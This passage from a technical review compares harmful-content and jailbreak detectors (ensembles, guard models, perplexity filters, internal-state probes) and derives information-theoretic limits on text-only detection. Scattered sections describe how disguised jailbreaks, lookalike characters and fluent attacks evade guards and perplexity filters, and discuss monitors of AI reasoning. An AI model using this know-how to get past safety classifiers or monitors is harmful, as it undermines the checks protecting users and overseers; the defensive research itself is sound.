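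The ensemble's advantage over the best single model was modest. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories and so counts rare categories as much as common ones. The first two columns of scores come from cross-validation, where a model trains on four-fifths of the data and is tested on the rest. The single-model scores are averages over the five parts, while the ensemble's are calculated on all tweets at once with three votes per tweet, so small differences between the two mean little.

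| Task | Best single model | Winning ensemble | Ensemble on the hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 86.6 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| Democratic order | 68.2 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Violence | 54.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| Defamation | 81.5 | 81.9 | 83.0 |

The gains in cross-validation range from 0.4 to 3.5 points. They are small partly because the six voters in the first two groups all agreed on about nine tweets in ten. The third group could change the outcome on only 3.5% to 7.1% of tweets.

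Steigerwald and colleagues attribute the result to independent errors, but they measured how often the voters agreed, not how often they were wrong on the same tweets. Agreement was lowest on the democratic-order task, at 0.142 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Much of that disagreement arose because three of the nine voters had trained without the "nothing" category, which covers 87% of the tweets, and so could never vote for it.

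Choosing ensemble members by their cross-validation scores can also lower test performance when examples are rare. On the violence task, later versions of the ensemble raised the cross-validation score from 57.2 to 66.3, but the score on the hidden test set fell from 54.8 to 51.1.

Stacking gave a similarly small gain in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), which combined classifiers that use the internal states of language models. The best single classifier had an average F1 of 86.7%, and the best combination reached 87.7%. The true gain may be a little smaller, because 87.7% was the highest score among all eleven possible combinations of four models. Combinations across model families tended to beat those within one family, as expected from the formula if models from different families make less correlated errors.

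Reflex-Guard offers seven classifiers from which an operator picks one, although Ahmed and colleagues call them an ensemble. Their F1 scores ranged from 90.8% to 95.5%. All seven take the same 384 numbers from the encoder as input, so none could recover information the encoder had discarded. Five of the seven are themselves ensembles of decision trees, and the best of these beat logistic regression by 1.3 points. That gap reflects both the benefit of combining trees and the benefit of using a more flexible kind of model.

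Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, vary the text as well as the detector. Their system, ARHOCD, is meant for social media posts whose authors alter the wording to evade filters. Such changes can be very effective: Chai and colleagues cite a test where lookalike letters and invisible characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. ARHOCD works in three steps:

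1. A language model rephrases the post several times while keeping its meaning.
2. Several detectors score the original and every rephrasing.
3. A neural network assigns a weight to each score, and the system compares the weighted average with a threshold.

The network initially gives less weight to detectors whose scores vary a lot between versions of the same post, and to versions on which the detectors disagree. Rephrasing may remove the altered spelling that fooled a detector, so errors on the new versions can differ from the error on the original. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on three datasets, covering hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

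The paper also proves a minimum probability that a plain average of the scores gives the correct decision, and this minimum rises towards 100% as more detectors and versions of a post are added. But the proof assumes that the scores are uncorrelated and that their expected average is on the correct side of the threshold. For example, three detectors scoring five versions of a post produce 15 scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and an expected value 0.3 from the threshold, the guaranteed minimum is 97% when the scores are uncorrelated but 72% when their correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, adding more scores could not raise the minimum above 73%.

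### How strong single detectors are

Combining detectors gains less when the best single one already makes few errors, but specialised products still made many errors in 2025. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of these products with six general-purpose language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. On the BELLS benchmark, whose overall score combines detection and false alarms, the general models scored between 0.825 and 0.926 and the products between 0.646 and 0.820. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, itself relied on a prompted general model, GPT-3.5.

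*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and found that specialised detectors had caught up with general models on plainly worded requests. The guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless prompts. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3%. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, but gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.19 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B.

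Waibl and colleagues deliberately kept these prompts easy by leaving out borderline cases. They also used only 300 harmless prompts. Zero false alarms in 300 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, and at that rate most flags would be wrong if 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful.

Specialised detectors did much worse on jailbreaks. When Waibl and colleagues applied the same disguises to harmless requests, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. It seems to have responded more to the disguise than to the request inside it. Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms and did not catch more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet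 4.5, while its detection rate barely changed.

General models do not always do best on difficult tasks, however. On the German tweets, fine-tuning beat prompting for all five language models that Steigerwald and colleagues tried. For the largest, with 128 billion parameters, the gain ranged from 7 to 36 points of macro-F1. The tweets' labels depended on fine legal and political distinctions that thousands of examples may convey better than a prompt. Fine-tuning a single model improved scores much more than combining fine-tuned models did.

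### Whether a guard needs to reason

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning is generated from the prompt, so it adds no information about the label, but it could still help a model use the information it has. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this by training two versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same 127,465 examples. The version trained to write its reasoning before the verdict had an average F1 score of 81.35% on public benchmarks, compared with 81.42% for the version trained to give only the verdict.

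Na also generated the reasoning several times for each text and took a majority vote, which is an ensemble made from one model. The vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of texts. The repeated answers were so similar that voting could correct few errors.

LeanGuard, a smaller encoder without reasoning, reached 82.90%. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while a reasoning guard whose scores clustered near 0 and 1 caught 10.1%. The two differ in design and initial training as well as in reasoning, so this gap is weaker evidence than the Llama comparison. The same caveat applies to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), where a guard without reasoning scored 77.31 on harmful replies and a larger reasoning guard scored 76.56.

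*Reflect-Guard* (2026) found that adding explicit reflection raised the share of disguised prompts a guard caught from 51.3% to 92.1%, and its F1 across all prompts from 77.0% to 84.2%. But overall precision fell by 9.8 points, so part of the improvement came from flagging more prompts. A comparison at equal false-positive rates would show how much of the improvement remains. Reasoning may well matter more for disguised requests than for the mostly plain ones in standard benchmarks.

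### Errors by type of text

An average score may not show which harmless texts a detector flags and which harmful ones it misses. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. A consultancy working for the service's vendor commissioned and funded the audit, though Tuzhykov states that the vendor had no editorial control. Language models wrote all 2,332 test messages, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages.

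The false alarms were concentrated in harmless texts that closely resembled harmful ones.

| Type of harmless text | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful message edited to remove the harm | 10 | 171 |
| Legitimate message on the same topic | 8 | 624 |
| Warning or educational text | 0 | 133 |
| Victim's account of a past incident | 0 | 126 |
| Unrelated everyday message | 0 | 99 |

If 1% of messages were harmful, between 18% and 36% of flags would be correct in the three English categories that had any false alarms. The share would be higher in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer harmless messages that resemble harmful ones.

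The service's misses depended heavily on who was speaking. It flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and 89.9% of victims' accounts of ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of reports by third parties. Tuzhykov did not test the optional settings the service offers for such reports. Results also varied with the model that wrote the test messages. The service caught 93.6% of harmful messages written by Claude and 67.9% of those written by Qwen, although the Qwen sample had only 28 harmful messages.

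Some of these errors have simple remedies. In the gambling category, the service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless English messages perfectly (AUROC 1.000), yet it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them all with no false alarms. Across three identical runs, 3.2% of messages received different decisions, and averaging repeated calls could stabilize those decisions. Averaging would probably do little for the missed third-party reports, because whatever causes the service to overlook them affects every call.

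## Surprisal and supervised detectors on the same texts

No published study appears to have compared surprisal with an ensemble of supervised classifiers on the same harmful texts, but several have compared it with single classifiers. On harmful requests in ordinary English, the better classifiers scored dozens of points higher than surprisal. Combining classifiers usually adds only a few points, so an ensemble would probably not change that order.

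### Plainly worded requests

Llorente-Saguer provides the most direct comparison. The test set had 670 harmful prompts from the public collections AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 750 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 500 were ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 250 were prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer computed each prompt's perplexity under twelve small language models, three from each of four families: a base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one whose refusal mechanism had been removed.

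Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.515 to 0.667 across the 12 models and averaged 0.587. These figures overstate perplexity's performance, because the study chose whether high or low perplexity indicated harm based on which worked better on the test prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, perplexity caught at most 0.4% of harmful prompts. Flagging prompts at random at the same rate would have caught 1%, so the prompts with the most extreme scores were mostly harmless.

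The study's own detector reads a model's internal states. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token as a list of about 900 to 2,000 numbers. The detector works in three steps:

1. It takes the highest value of each number across the prompt's tokens, which gives one list for the whole prompt.
2. From 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, it learns a direction, meaning a weight for each number.
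3. It multiplies a new prompt's numbers by these weights and adds the results to get a score.

The simplest weights are the average list for harmful examples minus the average list for harmless ones. These gave an AUROC of 0.975 and caught 70.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Adjusting the weights so that harmful examples ranked above harmless ones more often raised the figures to 0.982 and 79.7%. The table compares the adjusted weights with perplexity and four publicly available safety classifiers.

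| Detector | Input | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Learned direction | Internal states | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | Internal states | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | Text | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Perplexity | Text | 0.515–0.667 | 0–0.4% |

The two best detectors are guard models that read the text. They have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the models used for the learned direction had about 1 billion or fewer. The harmful prompts were also public by 2024, so the guards may have been trained on similar ones.

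ShieldGemma did badly mainly because of the XSTest prompts. It detected between 80.0% and 95.4% of each harmful collection when the harmless texts were Alpaca instructions, but between 14.5% and 30.5% when they were XSTest prompts. WildGuard detected at least 97.5% in every pairing.

The learned direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost equally well in models that could no longer refuse, with AUROCs within 0.003 of the instruction-trained versions. In the four instruction-trained models, reading only the last token of a prompt in chat format gave a direction about 73 degrees from the one that used all the tokens, so there was no single "harm direction". The last-token direction was more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.993 and 90.8% of harmful requests caught.

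All of these prompts were single English messages without disguises.

### Five public datasets

Yang and colleagues compared Prefix Probing with more kinds of detector on about 7,300 prompts from five datasets. The table gives average F1 scores, with a range for methods whose score depends on which of eight language models they use.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Asking the language model directly | 82.9–86.7% |
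| Prefix Probing | 78.6–86.1% |
| WildGuard | 85.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 84.5–85.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 74.6% |
| Supervised classifier on internal states | 73.3–75.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 66.9% |
| Perplexity above 50 | 23.4–36.9% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, two sizes | 21.5–22.9% |

Tuning the perplexity threshold would probably not close the gap, since perplexity also ranked harmful prompts poorly in Llorente-Saguer's study.

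Llama Prompt Guard 2, a supervised classifier, did worse than perplexity. Its developer trained it mainly to recognise attempts to attack a model, and it scored below 2% on two datasets of ordinary harmful content. A classifier's advantage depends on whether its training labels match the harm label in the test.

Prefix Probing, whose score is the difference between two surprisals, did about as well as the best guard models. Surprisal can therefore be a strong signal when the probabilities reflect someone's judgments about harm, such as a safety-trained model's probability of refusing.

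Guard models have improved since these tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that the two sizes of an earlier guard in the same series had average F1 scores of 90.9% and 92.1% on seven sets of prompts, compared with 85.8% for WildGuard.

### Garbled text

Surprisal is most likely to work against attacks made of machine-generated gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas detected almost all such attacks using perplexity and length, while a classifier trained only on ordinary sentences might miss them. Attackers can also target the classifier, and some of the attacks Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected were built to make Llama Guard classify a harmful prompt as safe.

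The paper's main test shows how much of surprisal's advantage disappears when attacks are fluent. It compared three kinds of fluent attack with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have the same spread of perplexities. By design, this made perplexity averaged over the whole text almost useless, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.51 across six models. The best windowed filters still reached 0.77 to 0.91, because parts of the attacks remained unusually surprising. The paper's own method, which tracks sustained rises in entropy, reached 0.82 to 0.91.

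Alshaalan and Rodrigues also combined these scores with Llama Guard on 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks. Only prompts that scored above a threshold went to Llama Guard, and the rest passed without further checks.

| Setup | F1, first Llama Guard | F1, second Llama Guard | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.81 | 0.73 | None |
| Windowed surprisal, then guard | 0.81 | 0.73 | 18.2% and 13.5% |
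| Entropy changes, then guard | 0.82 | 0.73 | 42.2% and 33.8% |

The extra scores saved computation but hardly changed accuracy. However, this arrangement can only cancel flags the guard would have raised. On its own, the first Llama Guard missed 15% of attacks and the second missed 33%, and the experiment could not show whether surprisal would have caught any of the missed attacks.

### Unfamiliar data

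Supervised classifiers can also fail on harmful text that differs from their training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of seven language models. Each classifier learned from harmless Alpaca instructions and one collection of harmful prompts. The classifiers were 98.8% to 100% accurate on unseen prompts from the same two collections they were trained on, but they caught 0% to 43.4% of the prompts in two other harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

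Three further experiments suggest what the classifiers had learned:

- **Sentence patterns.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o reworded the same prompts to change their structure, the classifiers flagged at most 17.3%.
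- **Trigger words.** On the harmless XSTest prompts, which include a question about how to "kill" a Python process, false-positive rates were 40% to 80%.
- **Word counts.** A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, and usually above 95%.

Naive Bayes is a supervised detector that is also based on surprisal. It estimates how probable each word is in harmful text and in harmless text, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, its score is S_B − S_H, the text's surprisal under a very simple language model of harmless text minus its surprisal under a similar model of harmful text. With labels for both classes, even crude surprisal scores can perform almost as well as a classifier that uses internal states, at least on data similar to the training data.

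The prompts contained enough information to classify them. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether each prompt was harmful, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The classifiers' failures therefore came from how they used the text, and are not evidence of a limit on detecting harm from text alone.

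These results seem to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's, where a direction learned from AdvBench had an average AUROC of 0.961 on HarmBench. Part of the difference is that Wang and colleagues kept the threshold from training, while AUROC measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. If every harmful prompt in a new collection scores 0.4, every harmless one scores 0.1, and the threshold from training is 0.5, the AUROC is 1 but the detector detects none of the harmful prompts.

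Their training data may also have encouraged a shortcut. One of their two harmful training collections is called ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless examples were instructions. A classifier could separate those two sets by treating questions as harmful, but it would then miss the direct instructions in AdvBench. Llorente-Saguer found and removed a similar shortcut. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99.

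Perplexity thresholds transfer badly too. *ChannelGuard* (2026), which tests defences for systems of several AI agents, set a perplexity threshold using encyclopedia text and applied it to general-knowledge questions. The filter blocked all 30 harmless questions when the agents ran on GPT-5, and 40% when they ran on Qwen or Llama models. LLM-Guard, a ready-made safety filter, blocked 0% to 6.7%. On the Qwen and Llama models, the perplexity filter also let through 70% of prompt injections. The samples are small, but the difference between 100% and 6.7% is too large to be due to chance.

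Changing the threshold cannot always restore a detector's accuracy on unfamiliar text. In Tuzhykov's audit, the commercial service flagged a smaller share of the harmful messages written by Qwen than of those written by Claude, while its false-positive rate rose from 0.7% to 7.7%. If all the scores had shifted in one direction, one of the two rates would have improved. But the Qwen sample had only 26 harmless messages, so the 7.7% rate comes from two errors.

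### Few labels

A perplexity filter needs almost no labelled data, so it should have an advantage when examples of harm are scarce. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against jailbreaks, lists the need for substantial training data as a typical drawback of trained classifiers.

Detectors built on existing language models need much less labelled data. In Llorente-Saguer's study, the simple difference of averages stopped improving at about 50 examples of each class. Yang and colleagues used 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts to search for Prefix Probing's openings. Asking a general model whether a prompt is harmful needs no labelled examples, and it did far better than perplexity on the five public datasets.

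Perplexity also needs some labels to establish whether high or low values indicate harm. Its remaining advantage is that a very small model can calculate it. This matters less when the responding model is available, because Prefix Probing adds only a few milliseconds and reading the model's internal states during normal processing adds about four.

### Testing whether one score adds to another

A weak detector can still improve a stronger one if it identifies harmful texts that the stronger one misses, so ranking detectors separately does not show whether they are worth combining. Log-loss, a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, can be used to test this. If a model gives probability q to a text's actual label, its loss on that text is log₂(1/q) bits, which is 0.15 bits when q is 0.9 and 3.32 bits when q is 0.1.

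To find out whether surprisal adds to a classifier, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Score a set of labelled texts with both detectors, using texts that neither detector trained on.
2. On half of the texts, fit one model that predicts the label from the classifier's score alone, and another that uses both scores.
3. Calculate each model's average log-loss on the other half.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first.

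With A as the classifier's score and B as the surprisal, the result estimates the conditional mutual information:

loss(A) − loss(A, B) ≈ I(Y;B|A)

This works because a perfectly fitted model's expected log-loss equals the conditional entropy of the label given the scores. Repeating the comparison with surprisal as the starting score shows how much the classifier adds to surprisal.

In this invented example, the held-out half contains 200 texts, and each score has only two values.

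| Classifier | Surprisal | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Ordinary | 72 | 8 |
| Flags | High | 9 | 1 |
| Passes | Ordinary | 10 | 90 |
| Passes | High | 9 | 1 |

Suppose that the fitted models' probabilities match these proportions exactly. Among the 110 texts that the classifier passes, 19 are harmful, so a model with only the classifier's score gives each of them a 17% chance of harm. A harmful text in this group costs 2.53 bits. If its surprisal is high, a model with both scores gives it a 90% chance of harm, and the cost falls to 0.15 bits. Averaging over all 200 texts gives:

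| Scores used | Average log-loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 bits |
| Surprisal | 0.942 bits |
| Classifier | 0.576 bits |
| Both | 0.469 bits |

The classifier adds 0.473 bits of information to surprisal. Surprisal provides only 0.058 bits by itself but adds 0.107 bits to the classifier, because it separates out nine harmful texts that the classifier passes. Most of the 0.107 bits comes from those nine texts, so the estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.04 bits.

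The fitted models must be flexible enough to use the scores. Harmful texts might have either very high surprisal, as gibberish does, or very low surprisal, as stock phrases do. A model that assumes risk always rises with surprisal would miss that pattern, so it is safer to divide surprisal into ranges or fit a curve. But a model that is too flexible can overfit, which raises its held-out loss and can make the estimated gain negative. If the classifier-only model is poorly fitted, adding surprisal may seem to help merely because the second model fits better.

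The result also depends on how common harm is in the test set. Half of the texts in the example are harmful, so the initial uncertainty about whether a text is harmful is 1 bit. If 1 in 1,000 texts were harmful, it would be only about 0.011 bits, and no score could remove more than that on average. Dividing the uncertainty removed by the initial uncertainty makes test sets easier to compare, although the resulting fraction can still change with the mix of texts.

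If adding surprisal to a classifier's score produces a real gain in detection, and both scores come from the same text, then the classifier has not reached the text-only limit. An ideal text-only detector would output the exact probability of harm given the text, and surprisal could add nothing to it. But a classifier may still be far from the limit even if surprisal adds nothing, because both scores may leave out the same information.

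## What mutual information implies for any text-only detector

No detector's score can contain more information about harm than the text the detector reads. This implies limits on error rates and on how many harmful texts a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate.

### Processing cannot add information

Let Z be whatever a text-only detector produces from the text X. It could be an average surprisal, the scores of every member of an ensemble, or a guard model's written reasoning and verdict. The data processing inequality limits how much Z can reveal about the harm label:

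I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

To prove it, count the information in the text and the output together, in either order:

I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

The detector computed Z from the text, so Z tells nothing new to someone who already has the text, and I(Y;Z|X) is zero. That leaves:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

The last term, the information in the text that the detector failed to capture, cannot be negative.

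The proof assumes the detector is fixed before the message arrives. Training helps a detector interpret text, but what it learned is the same for every message, so it cannot separate two identical ones. The detector may use randomness, as a guard model does when it samples its reasoning, if that randomness is independent of the label given the text. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), which derives error limits for diagnosing pupils' algebra mistakes, states the same condition. The inequality does not cover a guard model that looks up the sender's account or one that memorised the labels of the test messages.

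Texts contain at least as much information about the label as any scores computed from them. In the invented example of 200 texts scored by a classifier and by surprisal, the two scores together removed 0.531 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the texts must contain at least that much information about it.

### From bits to error rates

Suppose that a share q of the messages with a particular text are harmful. A detector has to treat them all alike or choose among them at random, so its lowest possible error rate on that text is q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. The average of these minimums over all texts is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any text-only detector can reach. The uncertainty left by a text with harmful share q is:

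h(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))

This curve rises from 0 bits at q = 0 to 1 bit at q = ½ and flattens on the way up, so it never falls below the straight line 2q. A text's uncertainty in bits is therefore at least twice its minimum error, which gives an upper bound on the Bayes error. The same flattening means that, for a given average error, uncertainty is greatest when every text is equally unclear, which gives a lower bound. With e as the Bayes error:

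h(e) ≥ H(Y|X) and e ≤ H(Y|X)/2

Hu and Xing (2013), in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*, trace the first bound to Robert Fano in 1952 and the second to Kovalevskij in 1965. If the text leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, the Bayes error lies between 0.11 and 0.25. Both extremes are possible:

| Population | Harmful share for a given text | Uncertainty left | Bayes error |
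|---|---|---|---|
| All texts equally unclear | 11% | 0.50 bits | 11% |
| Half the messages clear, half evenly split | 0% or 50% | 0.50 bits | 25% |

The earlier set of 200 requests, with its poems and vulnerability scans, is a population of the second kind. An operator cannot tell from the number of bits alone which kind they face, and one kind produces more than twice as many errors as the other.

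These bounds are of little use when harm is rare. As Hu and Xing note, the Bayes error never exceeds the share of the rarer class. If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, a detector that flags nothing is wrong only 0.1% of the time. A detector that catches 80% of harmful messages at a 1% false-positive rate is wrong 1.02% of the time, yet most operators would prefer it. The error rate counts a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad. Hu and Xing make the same point about medical diagnosis, where telling a sick person they are healthy is the more serious mistake.

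### Limits on operating points

For rare harm it is more useful to bound the true- and false-positive rates directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For harmful and harmless texts it is:

KL(harmful‖harmless) = Σ p(x | harmful) log₂ [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)]

This is the average log-likelihood ratio over harmful texts. It measures how many bits of evidence a typical harmful text provides that it is harmful.

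Processing cannot increase this divergence either. A decision to flag or pass is a processed version of the text with only two outcomes, so:

d(TPR‖FPR) ≤ KL(harmful‖harmless)

Here d is the same divergence for two outcomes:

d(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

No text-only detector can catch 80% of harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate unless the KL divergence of the harmful-text distribution from the harmless-text distribution is at least 0.8 log₂ 80 + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.99), or about 4.6 bits.

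| Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Divergence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2.0 bits |
| 80% | 1% | 4.6 bits |
| 80% | 0.1% | 7.3 bits |
| 80% | 1 in 6,300 | 9.4 bits |

Each tenfold cut in false positives requires about 2.7 more bits. The last row shows the false positive rate a detector would need to match Meta's 91% share of correct enforcement when 0.2% of items are harmful.

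The required divergence does not depend on how common harm is, but mutual information does. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector in the second row supplies about 0.0046 bits per message. The label has only 0.0114 bits of uncertainty at that rate, so the detector removes about 40% of it.

The bound can also show how easy a test set is. WildGuard caught 99.6% of the harmful prompts in Llorente-Saguer's test at a 1% false-positive rate. Apart from sampling error, this is possible only if the divergence between the test's harmful and harmless prompts is at least 6.6 bits.

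Meeting the requirement does not guarantee that a detector can reach the operating point. In the set of 200 requests, all the harmful messages ask for vulnerabilities, and so do a third of the harmless ones. The divergence is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At a 1% false-positive rate, the bound allows a detector to catch up to 38% of harmful requests. It can actually catch only 3%, because staying within that rate means flagging no more than a random 3% of the vulnerability requests. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) makes a related criticism of KL-based bounds, describing their guarantees as weak because they show that errors cannot vanish when information is scarce, but not how large the errors become.

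The bound can also exclude nothing. If a phrase appears only in harmful texts, the divergence is infinite, even if only one harmful text in a million contains it. The exact limit is the ROC curve of the likelihood ratio, but computing that curve requires far more knowledge of the two distributions than computing a single number does.

Researchers have used the same tools for other kinds of detection. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) measures how well a hidden message escapes notice by the divergence between innocent messages and altered ones. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) applies the idea to machine-written text. If tokens are independent and the false-alarm rate is fixed, the share of machine-written texts that a detector misses shrinks exponentially with text length, at a rate equal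 to the divergence per token. Models that imitate people more closely have a smaller divergence, so their text is harder to detect.

A malicious sender who copies the wording of legitimate requests makes the malicious and legitimate distributions more alike, which lowers the limit on how well any detector can perform. Longer text then doesn't help, because a copied request of 300 words provides no more evidence than one of three words.

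### What only context can add

The chain rule splits the information in the text and the context together into two parts:

I(Y;X,C) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;C|X)

Suppose 100 people send exactly the same request, and 90 of them are legitimate and 10 are malicious. Within this group, the text gives no information about which users are malicious. Now suppose the company offers to verify users' professional roles, and 80% of the legitimate users but only 10% of the malicious ones are verified.

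| | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 72 | 1 |
| Not verified | 18 | 9 |

Before verification, the uncertainty is h(0.1), or 0.469 bits. Afterwards, it is 0.104 bits for the 73 verified users and 0.918 bits for the other 27, a weighted average of 0.324 bits. Verification therefore adds about 0.145 bits of information that no detector could get from the text alone.

The lowest possible error rate, however, is still 10%. Most users in both rows are legitimate, so flagging nobody produces the fewest errors, with or without verification. Verification helps by reducing the number of legitimate users an operator has to flag to catch most of the malicious ones. An operator who flags every unverified user catches 9 of the 10 malicious users and flags 18 of the 90 legitimate ones. Without verification, catching 9 of the 10 means flagging 81 of the 90.

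*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on such gains. The paper studies monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning as well as its prompt, but the proof applies to any additional input. An ideal monitor's accuracy can rise by at most √(2I), where I is the conditional mutual information in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). Accuracy cannot improve if I is zero, and it may not improve even if I is positive. In the verification example, the limit is 45 percentage points, but the actual gain is zero.

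It is easy to confuse what context adds with what a weak detector leaves unread. Let S be a detector's score. The label's uncertainty then has four parts:

H(Y) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;X|S) + I(Y;C|X) + H(Y|X,C)

Suppose that a crude detector flags all the vulnerability requests among the 200 but also half of the poems. The parts are:

| Part | Bits | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| I(Y;S) | 0.12 | The detector already does |
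| I(Y;X\|S) | 0.19 | A better reading of the text |
| I(Y;C\|X) | 0.50 | Knowing who has permission |
| H(Y\|X,C) | 0.00 | Nothing remains |

A topic label that distinguishes poems from code would add 0.19 bits to this detector's score. The topic is already in the text, so the label would add nothing for a detector that made full use of the text, and a researcher could mistake the gain for evidence that context is valuable. To measure what context contributes beyond the text, a study needs to use the best available text-only detector as its baseline.

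### A ceiling on recovering meaning

Cheng and Cotterell apply the same reasoning to a broader problem: how well a system that sees only words can recover what the speaker meant. In their model, a speaker in a context C intends a meaning M and chooses an utterance U. A system turns the utterance into a representation, such as a language model's internal state, and a decoder guesses the meaning from it. If |M| is the number of possible meanings and a is the probability of a correct guess, then:

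a ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − h(a)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

The proof combines Fano's inequality with the data processing inequality. Fano's inequality relates the decoder's errors to the uncertainty the representation leaves. Since the representation is computed from the utterance, it leaves at least as much uncertainty as the utterance does. The result holds however much text the system has learned from. The accuracy a appears on both sides of the bound, so Cheng and Cotterell solve for it numerically.

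The formula does not work for a yes-or-no harm label. With two possible answers, log₂(|M| − 1) is log₂ 1, which is zero, and the formula divides by it. The problem arises only in the last step of the proof. Before the division, Fano's inequality for an error rate e reads:

H(M|U) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(|M| − 1)

With two answers the last term vanishes, which leaves the binary bound h(e) ≥ H(Y|X).

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorem on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each stand for one meaning. The other five work like a cipher with the context as its key, so they reveal the meaning to someone who knows the context and nothing to anyone else. They made six languages by varying how often speakers use each type of symbol, so that the symbols carry anywhere from none to all of the information about the meaning. Small neural networks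 trained on symbols and meanings, without contexts, stayed below the theorem's ceiling in every language.

The formula's ceiling on accuracy is often well above what any decoder could achieve. When speakers use the unambiguous symbols 60% of the time, a perfect decoder gets those right and guesses one in ten of the others correctly. Its accuracy is 64%, while the formula's ceiling is about 81%.

The next test used subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" Among 904,996 short lines with one spoken or omitted pronoun, speakers omitted it in 20.3%. Cheng and Cotterell trained decoders on the internal states of six language models to identify the intended pronoun from twelve options. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 93–94%. Choosing the spoken pronoun if there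 was one, and "I" otherwise, scored 85%, and the decoders did little better. Three of the six models had also been trained on images, but this did not improve the results when the input was only text.

This ceiling may be too low. The calculation seems to reduce each line to one of thirteen forms (the twelve pronouns or an omission) and ignore clues in the rest of the sentence. A system that used those clues well could exceed 94% without contradicting the theorem.

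The last test covered meanings that vary continuously. In a game, a speaker sees three colour chips and describes one so that a partner can pick it out. Decoders predicted the colour from the description alone, using data from 38,975 successful rounds. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour in a colour space whose three dimensions each run from 0 to 1. No decoder's accuracy exceeded the ceiling of 70%.

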